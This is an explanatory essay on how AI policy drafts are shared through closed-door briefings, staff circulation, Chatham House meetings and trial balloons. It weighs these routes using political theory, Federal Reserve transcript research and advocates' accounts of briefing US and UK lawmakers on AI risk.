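# Closed-door briefings, trial balloons and limited circulation of AI policy drafts

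## What are the options between a public campaign and silence?

AI policy drafts are proposals for laws, executive orders or official guidance on artificial intelligence that no government has yet adopted. Lawmakers' aides, civil servants, companies, think tanks and advocacy groups write them. An author can publish a draft at once and campaign for it with press releases, open letters and appeals to voters, or say nothing about it. Between these extremes, an author can show theproposal to a limited audience, or show it widely without yet committing to it. Four ways to do this are closed-door briefings, staff-level circulation, meetings under the Chatham House Rule and trial balloons.

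Staying silent about a proposal need not mean giving up on it. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes the political scientist John Kingdon, who described people who work out a solution first and then wait in and around government for a problem to attach it to. This order makes sense because policymakers' attention often moves on before anyone can develop a workable answer from scratch. But other people can't check a proposal they haven't read, and there will be little time to fix any mistakes once the opportunity comes.

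### One proposal, four routes

Suppose a small nonprofit wants the US Congress to require government testing of the most advanced AI models before companies release them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill of this kind on November 10, 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. In his executive order of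 June 2, 2026, President Trump had asked only for a voluntary framework and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

The nonprofit's own first version is a much rougher two-page memo. *Legislative Proposals* (Beth, Saturno and Davis 2003), a guide from Congress's research service, lists what the developers of a bill should settle before they draft any legal language: its purpose, the actions and people it would regulate, the agency that would enforce it, whether that agency must act or may choose to, and what powers it would have. The nonprofit has settled the purpose, but its staff wrote "advanced models" without saying how advanced, named no agency and set no deadline for the tests. Under the memo, an agency short of testers could delay a release for a year by not running the tests.

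Four features of the route determine what happens to that memo: who sees the proposal, whether there is a text, whether outsiders can trace it to its author, and whether the author can disown it. The last two are easy to confuse. Tracing depends on evidence, such as a name on a file or a witness, while disowning depends on whether a denial or retreat would be believable and do the author little harm. An official whom everybody suspects of floating an idea may still be able to drop it without much embarrassment, because she never committed herself to it.

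In a closed-door briefing, outsiders inform officials or their staff with no public, press or published transcript. The nonprofit's director spends forty minutes with a senator's technology adviser and two committee aides. They mostly talk, though she may leave the memo behind. When the adviser asks who would do the testing, the director has no good answer. The three staffers know whose proposal it is, and nobody else does unless one of them talks. She could disown the idea in public fairly easily, since the only record is the memo and a few people's notes, but she could at most tell the adviser that she was thinking aloud.

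Staff-level circulation means showing a draft to the aides and civil servants who write policy before the lawmakers or senior officials they work for commit to it, and before anyone publishes it. By now the nonprofit has turned its memo into eleven pages of model legislation, which is bill text that an outside group writes for lawmakers to adopt or adapt. Aides strike out "advanced" and ask for a threshold. A committee lawyer adds a deadline, then asks whether the bill would override state laws and whether its penalties satisfy due process. Beth and his co-authors tell drafters to expect both questions. Staff need the exact wording to do this work, and anyone who has it can easily forward it. Companies also use this route. In October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the AI developer Anthropic had been privately pitching a draft bill,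 and the press had found out.

The senator can disown a staff draft more easily than the nonprofit that wrote it. She can truthfully say that she never approved it and that her staff read many such papers, while the nonprofit can only say that the wording was provisional. If she later publishes the text under her own name for comment, before formally introducing it, it becomes a discussion draft and is no longer in limited circulation.

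The third route is for the nonprofit to take its idea to a workshop of thirty people from AI companies, universities and government, held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else attended. Chatham House, the London policy institute that created the rule, notes that organisers who find it too loose can hold an event off the record instead. At the workshop, the director describes mandatory testing, and an engineer from a large developer explains why a 30-day wait would be awkward for a security patch. The following week, a participant may repeat both points in a memo without naming either speaker. The organisers may also publish a written summary, called a readout, which usually omits names too. Outsiders cannot trace the idea as long as the participants keep their word, so the director seldom needs to disown it, although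 the other twenty-nine participants know who proposed it.

A trial balloon is a proposal disclosed before its author commits to it, so that the author can see the reaction and still withdraw. The nonprofit can hardly float one alone, because it has no power to adopt the policy and a reporter has little reason to care that it is "considering" a position. It needs someone with that power. If the senator's office has taken over the idea, an aide can tell a journalist that the senator is weighing mandatory tests. Millions may read the story, but it will contain only a few lines attributed to a person familiar with the discussions. Such a story is a plant, a disclosure that leaders authorised but present as unofficial, rather than a leak, which nobody in charge authorised. If the companies and half the senator's party object by evening, her spokesman can say that she looks at many options and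 has decided nothing.

| Route | Who sees the proposal | Is there a text? | Can outsiders trace it to its author? | Can the author disown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-door briefing | A few officials or aides | At most a short memo | Only if someone present talks | In public, fairly easily; with those present, hardly |
| Staff-level circulation | Aides and civil servants, and anyone they forward it to | Yes, in exact wording | Yes, once a copy gets out | The lawmaker can; the outside drafter mostly cannot |
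| Chatham House Rule meeting | Invited participants, then whoever hears the idea from them | Sometimes a readout without names | Not if participants keep the Rule | Seldom necessary, since no name goes with the idea |
| Trial balloon | Press and public | A few lines in a news story | Often suspected, seldom proved | Yes, by design |

These are typical cases, and real ones can overlap. A briefing can end with a request for bill text, and a forwarded file can become a news story overnight. A trial balloon differs from the other routes because it reaches a wide audience and limits only the author's commitment.

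### Why an author might limit the audience

The simplest reason to show a draft privately first is that early versions contain errors. If the nonprofit had launched its memo with a press release, a critic would have found the missing deadline in an afternoon, and the press would have reported that safety campaigners want to let a government office delay new software indefinitely. In a meeting with three aides, the same gap leads to an awkward minute and a follow-up email.

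Publishing a proposal could also help its opponents. The companies that would have to submit their models could use the text to organise before the proposal has a single sponsor, and they could quote its worst sentence. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, an address to American political scientists, Schattschneider (1957) argued that slight changes in a conflict's visibility and extent are likely to have great consequences, and that the people involved know this and act on it. He noted that opponents of public housing pushed for local referenda to manipulate the policy's visibility. He also said that this way of looking at politics could not be proved, so it explains why an author would care about the size of the audience but doesn't show that a smaller one is better.

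A poor first impression may also attach to later versions. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes some of the mechanisms. Most people who hear of an idea give it only a moment's attention, so they never learn of the correction. Journalists draw on earlier coverage, and names are hard to change. In its early days, 80,000 Hours took some easy publicity for "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), and it is still associated with the idea after years of saying that most people should do something else. These mechanisms are plausible, but the example is one organisation's account of its own history and doesn't show how often such things happen. 80,000 Hours considers AI policy possibly the riskiest of the fields it recommends, because people still dispute whether the problem is legitimate,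 success is hard to measure, and much of the work involves coordinating groups with conflicting interests.

Discrediting exposure is publicity that damages a proposal or its authors before the proposal is ready to be defended. The nonprofit would face it if its proposal failed because a reporter got hold of the two-page memo, rather than because it published a careful bill and lost the argument. The harm from such exposure may reach other groups that want something similar. Limiting the audience does not remove the danger, because a few important people can form a bad first impression too. 80,000 Hours imagines a founder who takes a half-considered idea to every likely donor, comes across as naive, and leaves those donors less willing to meet the next person with a related plan. Congressional aides could react the same way.

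Asking around privately before going public also guards against one group's misjudgment. Suppose ten groups are each considering a campaign for mandatory testing, and that a premature campaign would set the cause back. Each group estimates the effect for itself, and even if the average estimate is right, the group with the most inflated estimate goes ahead. Its campaign then shapes the issue for the other nine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the unilateralist's curse. As a remedy, 80,000 Hours recommends running a project past informed people in the field and dropping it if a significant minority expects it to do significant harm, but not if they merely lack enthusiasm. Consulting a limited audience allows a group to make this check before it decides whether to go public.

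### The opposing worry

The check works only if the people consulted can see what the author missed. Suppose a memo has a serious flaw that each of five readers has an even chance of overlooking. If they judge independently, the chance that all five overlook it is about 3 percent. If they trained in the same place, read the same papers and share the author's assumptions, they may all overlook it together, and the chance stays near 50 percent. This is a real danger because authors tend to pick readers they know and trust. Although 80,000 Hours is cautious about publicity, it tells readers to gather many views and seek out the best arguments against their own approach. It adds that a big crowd of laypeople will often judge better than a handful of specialists.

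Deciding whether to show a draft to opponents is the hardest choice. A company lawyer who wants to block mandatory testing will probably read the text more closely than any of the nonprofit's allies. She is the person most likely to find a flaw in the draft, but also the most likely to damage it. Every option between a public campaign and silence has this problem to some degree.

The other half of the worry is that some people who would have to live with the rule will not hear of it in time. For mandatory testing, these include small developers who cannot afford a two-month delay, businesses that build products on other companies' models, and members of the public whom a dangerous release could hurt. They could help the author find flaws in the draft, but they may also want something different from what it proposes, and better wording would not resolve that. Schattschneider observed that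 one of the most conclusive ways to stop a conflict from growing is to provide no arena for it. Even an author who limits the audience to get an honest hearing for a rough idea does something very similar. The defence has to be that the limit is temporary and that a public stage will follow while objectors can still change the result.

### Five measures

Anyone comparing the routes has to weigh these considerations against each other, and five measures keep them apart.

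How well a route tests an idea depends on whether the proposal reaches people who could find a fatal fault in it, and whether they have reason to speak frankly. For the nonprofit, a good test would reveal the missing deadline and raise the possibility that no agency has the staff to do the work.

A route that reveals opposition to a proposal doesn't necessarily improve it, because an objection helps only if the author can use it. A trial balloon may show within a day that a dozen senators hate mandatory testing without showing what they would accept. A committee lawyer, by contrast, may fix every clause of a bill that has no chance of passing.

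How well a route protects a proposal from early exposure depends on how likely a leak is and how much damage it would do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who sees the proposal has a 2 percent chance of passing it to a reporter, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so is about 6 percent for a three-person briefing and about 33 percent for a twenty-person email list. A leaked email can also do more damage, because a reporter can print the text word for word, while a half-remembered conversation is easier to dispute.

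The process is less transparent because the public cannot find out who proposed the rule, to whom, or what changed as a result. This is true even if nobody notices. A readout helps somewhat, but if it omits names, readers still cannot tell whether an objection came from a company or a university.

Sharing a policy idea privately can reduce trust in the author or in the officials who listened, mostly when other people find out. Colleagues may resent that a nonprofit left them out. Voters may conclude that a senator had decided before the hearing. An aide may discover that a director described a bill to him as modest and to her donors as sweeping. But officials who privately hear a difficult idea from someone who admits its weak points may be more willing to believe that person next time.

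## Do people argue better behind closed doors?

Showing a proposal to a few people in private improves it only if they give more useful comments than they would in public. The usual reason to expect this is that people are more candid in private. An aide can admit that she doesn't understand a clause, and a company engineer can concede that a test would be cheap. But people who know that nobody else will hear them can also be lazier and more selfish.

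### Philosophers on publicity

Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, made the practical case for openness in his *Essay on Political Tactics*, written around the time of the French Revolution. He argued that legislators are constantly tempted to neglect the people they serve, and that a watching public gives them a reason to resist. He thought publicity also lets voters judge their representatives on what they did, and lets outsiders send an assembly information its members lack. He allowed a few exceptions, such as when disclosure would help an enemy.

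Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could succeed only while it stayed hidden. Showing rough drafts to a few critics before publication passes this test, because the practice would work just as well if a nonprofit announced it. But a nonprofit fails the test if it keeps a draft quiet so that small developers hear of it too late to object, since announcing that plan would defeat it. Whether a closed meeting passes therefore depends on why the participants closed it.

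*Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000), by the political theorist Jon Elster, uses history to examine how an audience affects the quality of reasoning. It compares the American convention of 1787, which met in secret in Philadelphia, with the French assembly of 1789 to 1791, which debated in front of noisy public galleries. Elster distinguishes arguing, in which people offer reasons that others might accept, from bargaining, in which they trade threats and promises. The Philadelphia delegates bargained bluntly. Those from South Carolina and Georgia warned that their states would stay out of the union if the constitution let Congress ban the slave trade, and they won a twenty-year delay. French speakers, with the public listening, had to talk about rights and the common good.

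Elster called this effect the civilizing force of hypocrisy, and he thought it could change outcomes as well as speeches. Suppose a lobbyist for a large AI developer wants testing rules that would burden its smaller rivals. She can't say so in public, so she argues that the government should test any model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Listeners would suspect her motive if the principle fitted her employer's interest perfectly, so she has to choose one that burdens her employer too. She will then find it awkward to ask for an exemption next year.

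But an audience can also make it harder for speakers to change their minds. James Madison, a delegate to the Philadelphia convention, recalled decades later that secrecy had left the delegates free to do so. He thought that if they had committed themselves publicly at the start, they would have felt bound to stay consistent. Elster agreed, and argued that publicity pushes people from bargaining towards arguing, while secrecy improves whatever arguing they still do. However, the two assemblies differed in more than secrecy. The French one had more than a thousand members and met during a revolution, while 55 delegates attended in Philadelphia, so the comparison does more to illustrate these effects than to prove them.

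In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), the political theorist Simone Chambers described how arguments can go wrong both in secret and in public. People who meet in secret may fall back on what she calls private reason, offering arguments that work only on those who share their interests or assumptions. Speaking to a mass audience may instead lead to plebiscitory reason, which is shallow and flattering because it aims to please as many listeners as possible. Chambers also separated two demands that publicity is supposed to make on speakers. They must explain their reasons clearly and coherently under questioning, and those reasons must be ones that everyone affected could accept. A closed meeting can meet the first demand if someone present disagrees and knows the subject, but it can hardly meet the second, because most of the people affected are not there.

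### Why a watched negotiator takes a harder line

Even sensible and well-meaning representatives can have reason to play to an audience, as the political scientist David Stasavage showed with a game-theoretic model in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004). A representative often knows more about a policy than the people she represents, and they can't be sure she is on their side. When they watch her negotiate, they treat each position she takes as evidence of her loyalty. She may therefore choose the position that looks loyal over the one her information supports.

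Suppose Ana negotiates for a coalition of AI safety groups and Ben for an association of developers. Ana's members want 90 days of government testing before each release, and Ben's want none. Both have seen the results of a confidential trial, in which 30 days of testing caught nearly every problem that 90 days did and delayed hardly any products. A 30-day law would be worth 3 points to each side. If neither negotiator proposes it, there is no law and both get 0. If only one proposes it, the other accepts it a third of the time, so each side gets 1 point on average.

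Behind closed doors, Ana and Ben should each propose 30 days, whatever the other does. If Ben proposes it, Ana gets 3 points by proposing it too and 1 by holding out. If he holds out, she gets 1 point by proposing it and 0 by holding out as well.

Now suppose the members can watch. They think there is an 80 percent chance that Ana is loyal and a 20 percent chance that the companies have won her over. If the companies have won her over, she will propose 30 days whatever the trial showed. If she is loyal, she will propose 30 days only if the trial supported it, and the members, who haven't seen the results, think there is a 50 percent chance that it did. Out of 100 negotiators like Ana, then, 40 would be loyal and propose 30 days, 20 would be disloyal and propose 30 days, and 40 would be loyal and demand 90. A member who hears Ana propose 30 days should lower his estimate of her loyalty from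 80 percent to 67 percent (40 out of 60). If she demands 90 days, he should raise it to 100 percent. Ana therefore loses standing with her members if she proposes 30 days, even when the trial supports it. Suppose that this loss is as bad for her as losing 2.5 points, and that Ben has the same problem with his members.

| Who proposes 30 days? | Behind closed doors (Ana, Ben) | In public (Ana, Ben) |
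|---|---|---|
| Both | 3, 3 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Only Ana | 1, 1 | −1.5, 1 |
| Only Ben | 1, 1 | 1, −1.5 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In public, each negotiator does better by holding out, whatever the other does. They end up with no law and 0 points each, although both would have preferred the half point from agreeing. If the penalty were below 1 point, both would still propose 30 days, and if it were above 2, both would hold out. Between 1 and 2, each would do what they expected the other to do.

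Posturing also hides what negotiators know. Ana now demands 90 days whether the trial went well or badly, so nobody can tell from her speech how it went. Once members expect every loyal negotiator to hold out, proposing 30 days looks like proof of betrayal, which makes the penalty even larger. Stasavage returned to this problem in a 2007 paper. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) summarises that paper as showing that if representatives care enough about their reputations, the urge to please stops them from passing on what they know.

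The example makes two assumptions that favour closed doors. The first is that Ana suffers no penalty in private, although her members will eventually see a 30-day law and may wonder how it came about. The second is that she is loyal. If the companies had won her over and the trial had shown that 30 days was useless, she could have given in quietly behind closed doors, but in public she would have had to keep asking for 90. This was Bentham's point, and it is why people should want to watch the talks unless they have good reason to trust their negotiator.

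Doubts about a negotiator's skill can have a similar effect. In Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, the people who send a negotiator don't know how well she can read her opponent. When those people can watch the talks, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would behind closed doors, to look more skilled than they are.

These models have only two sides, so they leave out anyone whom a private deal might hurt. At the World Trade Organization, governments first try to settle disputes in private consultations. Privacy seems to make settlement easier, but *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that it also lets governments strike deals at other countries' expense. In the testing example, Ana and Ben might agree on a 30-day review that large developers can afford and start-ups can't.

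### What changed when the Federal Reserve's transcripts became public

The best evidence on actual discussions comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates and meets in private about eight times a year. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect it to publish future ones too. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew that outsiders would one day read their words.

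Alan Greenspan, the FOMC's chairman, had warned a congressional committee that FOMC members needed to test half-formed ideas, and that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (quoted in Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*).

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use the episode to test a warning of this kind. The committee nearly always voted together, so the test relied on what people said. Ellen Meade had read the transcripts and recorded whether each speaker accepted Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower interest rate. The 1,205 positions she recorded for 1989 to 1997 showed much more disagreement than the votes did. Across 72 meetings in those years, members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman once they knew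 about the transcripts. The 2004 working paper of the same title reported such a change for opinions on both the current interest rate and the committee's "bias", its leaning on future policy.

A fall in dissent is hard to interpret on its own, because members may have hidden real doubts, or economic conditions may have left them less to disagree about. Hansen and colleagues measured many more features of the conversation and analyzed its two main parts separately. Members first described the state of the economy, largely from remarks they had prepared over several weeks. They then discussed what to do about interest rates, and because Greenspan spoke first, they had to respond to him on the spot. The researchers counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers in each meeting. They also estimated what each person talked about using a topic model, a statistical method that groups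 words that tend to occur together.

They began by comparing how the nineteen people on the committee in late 1993 spoke in the four years before the change and the four years after. After 1993, members began to give speeches in the interest-rate discussion. They spoke about 30 percent more words but made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. This comparison has weaknesses, because the Fed lightly edited its transcripts for readability after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions, and because the business cycle also affects what central bankers discuss.

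The researchers compared newer members with veterans in the same meetings, so anything that affected the whole committee, such as a recession or a change in editing, should largely cancel out. Any remaining difference should reflect concern for reputation, because newcomers still have to establish one, while outsiders have already formed an opinion of someone with twenty years at the Fed. The right-hand column below gives the estimated change for a newcomer relative to a colleague with twenty more years of experience.

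| What Hansen and colleagues counted | All members, after compared with before | Newcomers relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, interest-rate discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Statements, interest-rate discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions, interest-rate discussion | −29% | −52% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more and joined in less. In the economic discussion they cited more figures and raised a wider range of topics than veterans, which is consistent with extra preparation. In the interest-rate discussion they kept to a narrower set of topics, and their estimated probability of not dissenting from Greenspan rose by about 3.5 percent relative to veterans. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, had once described the motive, saying that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed tends to oppose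 the governors more gently.

The evidence for both findings has weaknesses. On the researchers' measure, dissent among members as a whole barely changed after 1993, and the difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer statistically significant when they used a more detailed topic model. They also found no significant difference when they made the same comparison using Meade and Stasavage's coding of dissent, though the estimate was in the same direction. This makes the case for conformity less secure than the collapse in questions would suggest, but it doesn't contradict the earlier result, which concerned the average member. To check the finding on preparation, the researchers ran a placebo test that treated October 1990 as the date of the change. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by about as much after this date as after the real one, although the estimate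 was too noisy to be statistically significant. Their use of data-related topics moved in the opposite direction, which is more reassuring.

### Did the discussions get better?

Fewer questions and more preparation could make a meeting better or worse, so Hansen and colleagues tried to estimate the net effect by measuring influence. They gave a member a high score if colleagues later took up her topics, especially colleagues who were influential themselves, much as a search engine ranks a page by the pages that link to it. After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by between 1.6 and 12.4 percent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers concluded that the gain from preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity, but they did not claim that interest-rate decisions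 improved. A newcomer who had become good at guessing what the chairman would raise next would also get a high score.

More recently, Iaryczower and colleagues reached a similar verdict for a different reason. Using records from 1970 to 2008, they built a model in which each member recommends looser or tighter policy based on imperfect private information about the economy. They then estimated how often members would have made the right recommendation with and without publicity. Publicity reduced dissent on average, as Meade and Stasavage had found, but it also led to more correct recommendations overall, with better results in recessions and worse ones in booms. Recommendations improved mainly because members who habitually favoured low or high rates suppressed that leaning to seem competent and unbiased. The researchers doubt that extra effort matters much, since members have large staffs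 to prepare them. All these results depend on the model, in which the researchers infer the right answer for each meeting statistically and assume that every member is either an expert who knows the state of the economy or someone less informed who wants to look like one.

This result appears to contradict the story of Ana and Ben, two well-informed people who behaved worse in front of an audience, but the audiences reward different things. Ana exaggerates her partisanship because her members want proof that she is on their side, while central bankers hide their partisanship because the people who judge them want proof of neutral expertise. Publicity pushes people towards whatever their audience admires, which helps a discussion when the audience admires good judgment.

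Members might also have moved their frank conversations to places where they weren't recorded. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that Greenspan visited governors individually before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. They argue that these visits don't explain their results, because he had less contact of this kind with the regional presidents, and the results became stronger when they excluded the governors. Still, the transcripts don't cover what members said outside the meetings, and opening up a formal meeting is likely to lead some participants to talk privately beforehand.

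### Lobbyists in letters and in public

Central bankers are supposed to serve the public, so we learn little from their behaviour about whether an audience can make selfish people sound less selfish. Daniel Naurin, a Swedish political scientist, tested Elster's idea on business lobbyists, who have an obvious private interest. In *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007) and related work, he examined how they argued in public and in private correspondence with officials at the European Commission, which drafts European Union laws. He also studied Sweden, where letters to the government are open to the public by default. If publicity has a civilizing effect, lobbyists should appeal mainly to their own interests in private and shift to the common good in public.

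Naurin found that lobbyists already used arguments about the public interest in private, and that openness did not make them more public-spirited. He had stated this conclusion in the subtitle of his 2004 dissertation on lobbying and transparency in the European Union.

This makes sense because a Commission official who wants to change a draft must justify the change to colleagues, and "this would save the chemical industry money" will do little to persuade them. A lobbyist who wants to be useful will give her reasons she can repeat. In public, he also has to show the companies that pay him that he is fighting for them, which is the same problem Ana has. But Naurin's evidence is about how people justify their demands. A lobbyist can write movingly about jobs and consumer safety while leaving out facts that would hurt his case, and officials may be unable to tell. Letters may also be more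 restrained than a conversation over lunch, because someone might later request them.

### How much of this applies to briefing an official?

None of these researchers observed an advocate alone with an official. Naurin's lobbyists are the closest comparison, since they were also outsiders trying to persuade someone with power. An AI safety nonprofit can expect public-interest arguments to be normal in a private meeting, and aides should not take them as a sign of good faith.

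The Fed committee is less like a briefing because its members vote, but the two are similar in that one person mostly decides. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in policy passes almost one for one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Hansen and colleagues likewise describe the committee under Greenspan as something like a group of advisers to a single decision-maker. Most members, like an advocate briefing a senator, could affect policy only by changing what the decision-maker thought.

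Secrecy encouraged committee members to voice half-formed ideas, but their colleagues could challenge them. When a reserve bank president said something doubtful, he had to answer to eighteen colleagues with their own economists, and he would face them again about six weeks later. The nonprofit's director can also speak freely in private, but she lacks the main safeguard the committee had. If she tells three aides that a 30-day test would catch most dangerous models, perhaps nobody present can contradict her, and she may never meet them again. An aide can restore part of that safeguard by asking for her sources, or by putting the same claim to a company engineer the next day.

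The kind of publicity differs too. The Fed's meetings stayed closed, and members knew only that outsiders would read their words five years later. Even that seems to have made them ask far fewer questions. An advocate who campaigns in public faces reporters and opponents the same day and presumably feels more pressure, although the Fed studies can't show how much. The studies may be more relevant to drafts circulated among staff, where each reader knows that a comment in the margin could turn up in the press.

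Officials can be under as much pressure as advocates. A senator who has promised voters to protect the AI industry can't easily ask in a public hearing whether mandatory tests would hurt it. In private, her adviser can ask, and the director can admit that she isn't sure. The posturing model fits well here, because both answer to people who might see doubt as weakness. It fits less well if the visitor is an academic who has no members or donors to please and therefore less to gain from privacy.

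The Bank of England found a way to get both candour and preparation from its interest-rate committee. Hansen and colleagues describe how members came to debate freely on the first day of each meeting and read prepared statements of their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years and leaving the first day unpublished. An advocate could similarly talk through a rough draft in private, then publish the final text with her reasons and sources. She couldn't wait eight years to publish, though, because objectors need to see the text while they can still change it.

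## What do private briefings to lawmakers and staff achieve?

The Federal Reserve's transcripts let researchers study what people said behind closed doors. Briefings rarely leave a transcript, so most of what outsiders know about AI briefings comes from the advocates who gave them. They describe in detail how the meetings worked, but they had no reliable way to tell how many minds they changed.

### From cold email to follow-up

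In the spring of 2023, Akash Wasil was helping the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, answer a government request for comments on AI accountability. He wanted to know how policymakers would react to his ideas, including a licensing regime for advanced AI. Before going to Washington, he consulted ten to twenty people who worked on AI governance. Most thought the work was important but confusing, several urged him to go, and one fairly prominent person told him not to. 80,000 Hours would treat objections from a significant minority as a reason to stop, but a single objection fell short of that.

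Wasil described the trip in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, which he wrote under the name Orpheus. He sent a short mass email to congressional aides who handled technology policy. It gave his employer's name, a bullet point or two on what the organisation did, and a line about the request for comments. The replies led to 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023, held in the aides' offices or by video call. Most of the aides he met were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director.

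He began each meeting by asking whether the aide had questions or would rather hear about his work, and most chose the latter. He introduced his organisation, said he was concerned about global security risks from advanced AI, sketched his ideas and paused. Some aides asked more about human extinction, while others asked about deepfakes, or how Congress could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many wanted the basics, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones.

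They also kept asking whether he had draft legislation. He had none, and concluded that aides take a visitor more seriously if he brings a short bill. (Other groups, such as the Center for AI Policy, have since put much of their effort into drafting legislation.) Halfway through the trip he began carrying a one-page summary, and he later regretted that the formal comments were more than twenty pages long. When the comments were finished, he sent them to everyone he had met, adding a personal note for those who had shown strong interest.

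About 10 percent of the offices told Wasil that their member was considering introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Most didn't have the time or desire to lead on the subject, even when the aide found the danger believable. Some aides introduced him to colleagues or sent him work their offices were drafting, and two members of Congress met him through their staff. He counted about four staffers who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill, or 6 to 8 percent of the people he met if every meeting was with a different person. Wasil thought that finding these allies and starting to build relationships with them probably accounted for most of what the trip achieved.

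The meetings tested Wasil's proposal in a limited way. An aide who has to ask what a language model is can tell him that his explanation is confusing, or that the office can't use an idea without bill text, but she is unlikely to notice that a licensing threshold would miss half the dangerous models. Wasil would have needed to put the same ideas to engineers, or to lawyers who draft regulations, to find that kind of flaw.

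### ControlAI's campaign in the UK

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI that would far surpass human abilities), ends its private briefings by asking lawmakers to sign a public statement. The statement cites warnings from scientists and AI company chiefs about the risk of extinction, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

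Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work in the UK, first described it in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025). She began by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow, then found that cold emails to everyone else worked better than she had expected. If nobody answered, she kept writing. Briefings typically lasted 45 minutes, with two ControlAI staff present, and she tried to end each one by asking which colleague she should see next.

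She judged that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for small tasks such as help with a speech. A member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, so members rarely had anyone in the office to research AI for them. Many said they valued the chance to ask basic questions. One stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask what they could do about it, and she has since brought up practical next steps earlier in her briefings.

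By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, split roughly equally between the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. One in three had publicly backed the statement, although early advisers had predicted that its wording would put everyone off. Her second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, runs to February 2026. By then she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone, and the campaign had more than 100 supporters. Andrea (2026) gave later totals for ControlAI as a whole. In July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) put the number of British supporters above 125.

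| Date | Briefings | Public supporters in the UK | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 70 UK parliamentarians, by one adviser | 1 in 3 of those briefed | García Martínez |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings in the UK, by one adviser | More than 100 | García Martínez |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers in several countries, and more than 90 US congressional offices | More than 110 | Andrea |
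| July 2026 | No new total | More than 125 | Ahmed |

According to ControlAI's own figure, which Andrea gives, about one in two of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign. Dividing the 100 supporters of February 2026 by the 126 parliamentarians one adviser met gives 79 percent, but that isn't a reliable success rate because the 100 are supporters of the whole campaign. Some may have met one of her colleagues or signed without a briefing.

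ControlAI's first ten supporters were the hardest to get, because nobody wanted to go first. Support then grew steadily with the number of briefings until there were 40 or 50 supporters, who began introducing colleagues, so each new supporter took less work to recruit. In January 2026 members of the House of Lords raised the threat from superintelligence in two debates, one of which was specifically about an international moratorium. By March, a member of the coalition had proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would recognise superintelligent AI as a danger to national security. Within about a year and a half of starting, ControlAI had helped to put its concern before Parliament, but Parliament had not adopted the prohibition it wanted.

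### Why thanks tell a briefer so little

Both briefers worried that they couldn't trust a warm reception. Wasil pointed out that congressional aides are supposed to be kind to visitors and will not tell someone that he wasted their time or left them with a worse opinion of AI safety. García Martínez made the same point about British parliamentarians. Both looked for actions that people were less likely to take out of politeness, such as introducing a colleague, sending a draft, sponsoring an event or taking a public position.

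A likelihood ratio measures how strongly such a signal indicates that a briefer has persuaded someone. It is the chance of seeing the signal from someone she has persuaded, divided by the chance of seeing it from someone she hasn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 percent of persuaded lawmakers and 95 percent of unpersuaded ones thank her. The ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.95, or about 1.04. If 60 percent of persuaded lawmakers but only 5 percent of unpersuaded ones will support her statement in public, the ratio for public support is 0.60 divided by 0.05, or 12.

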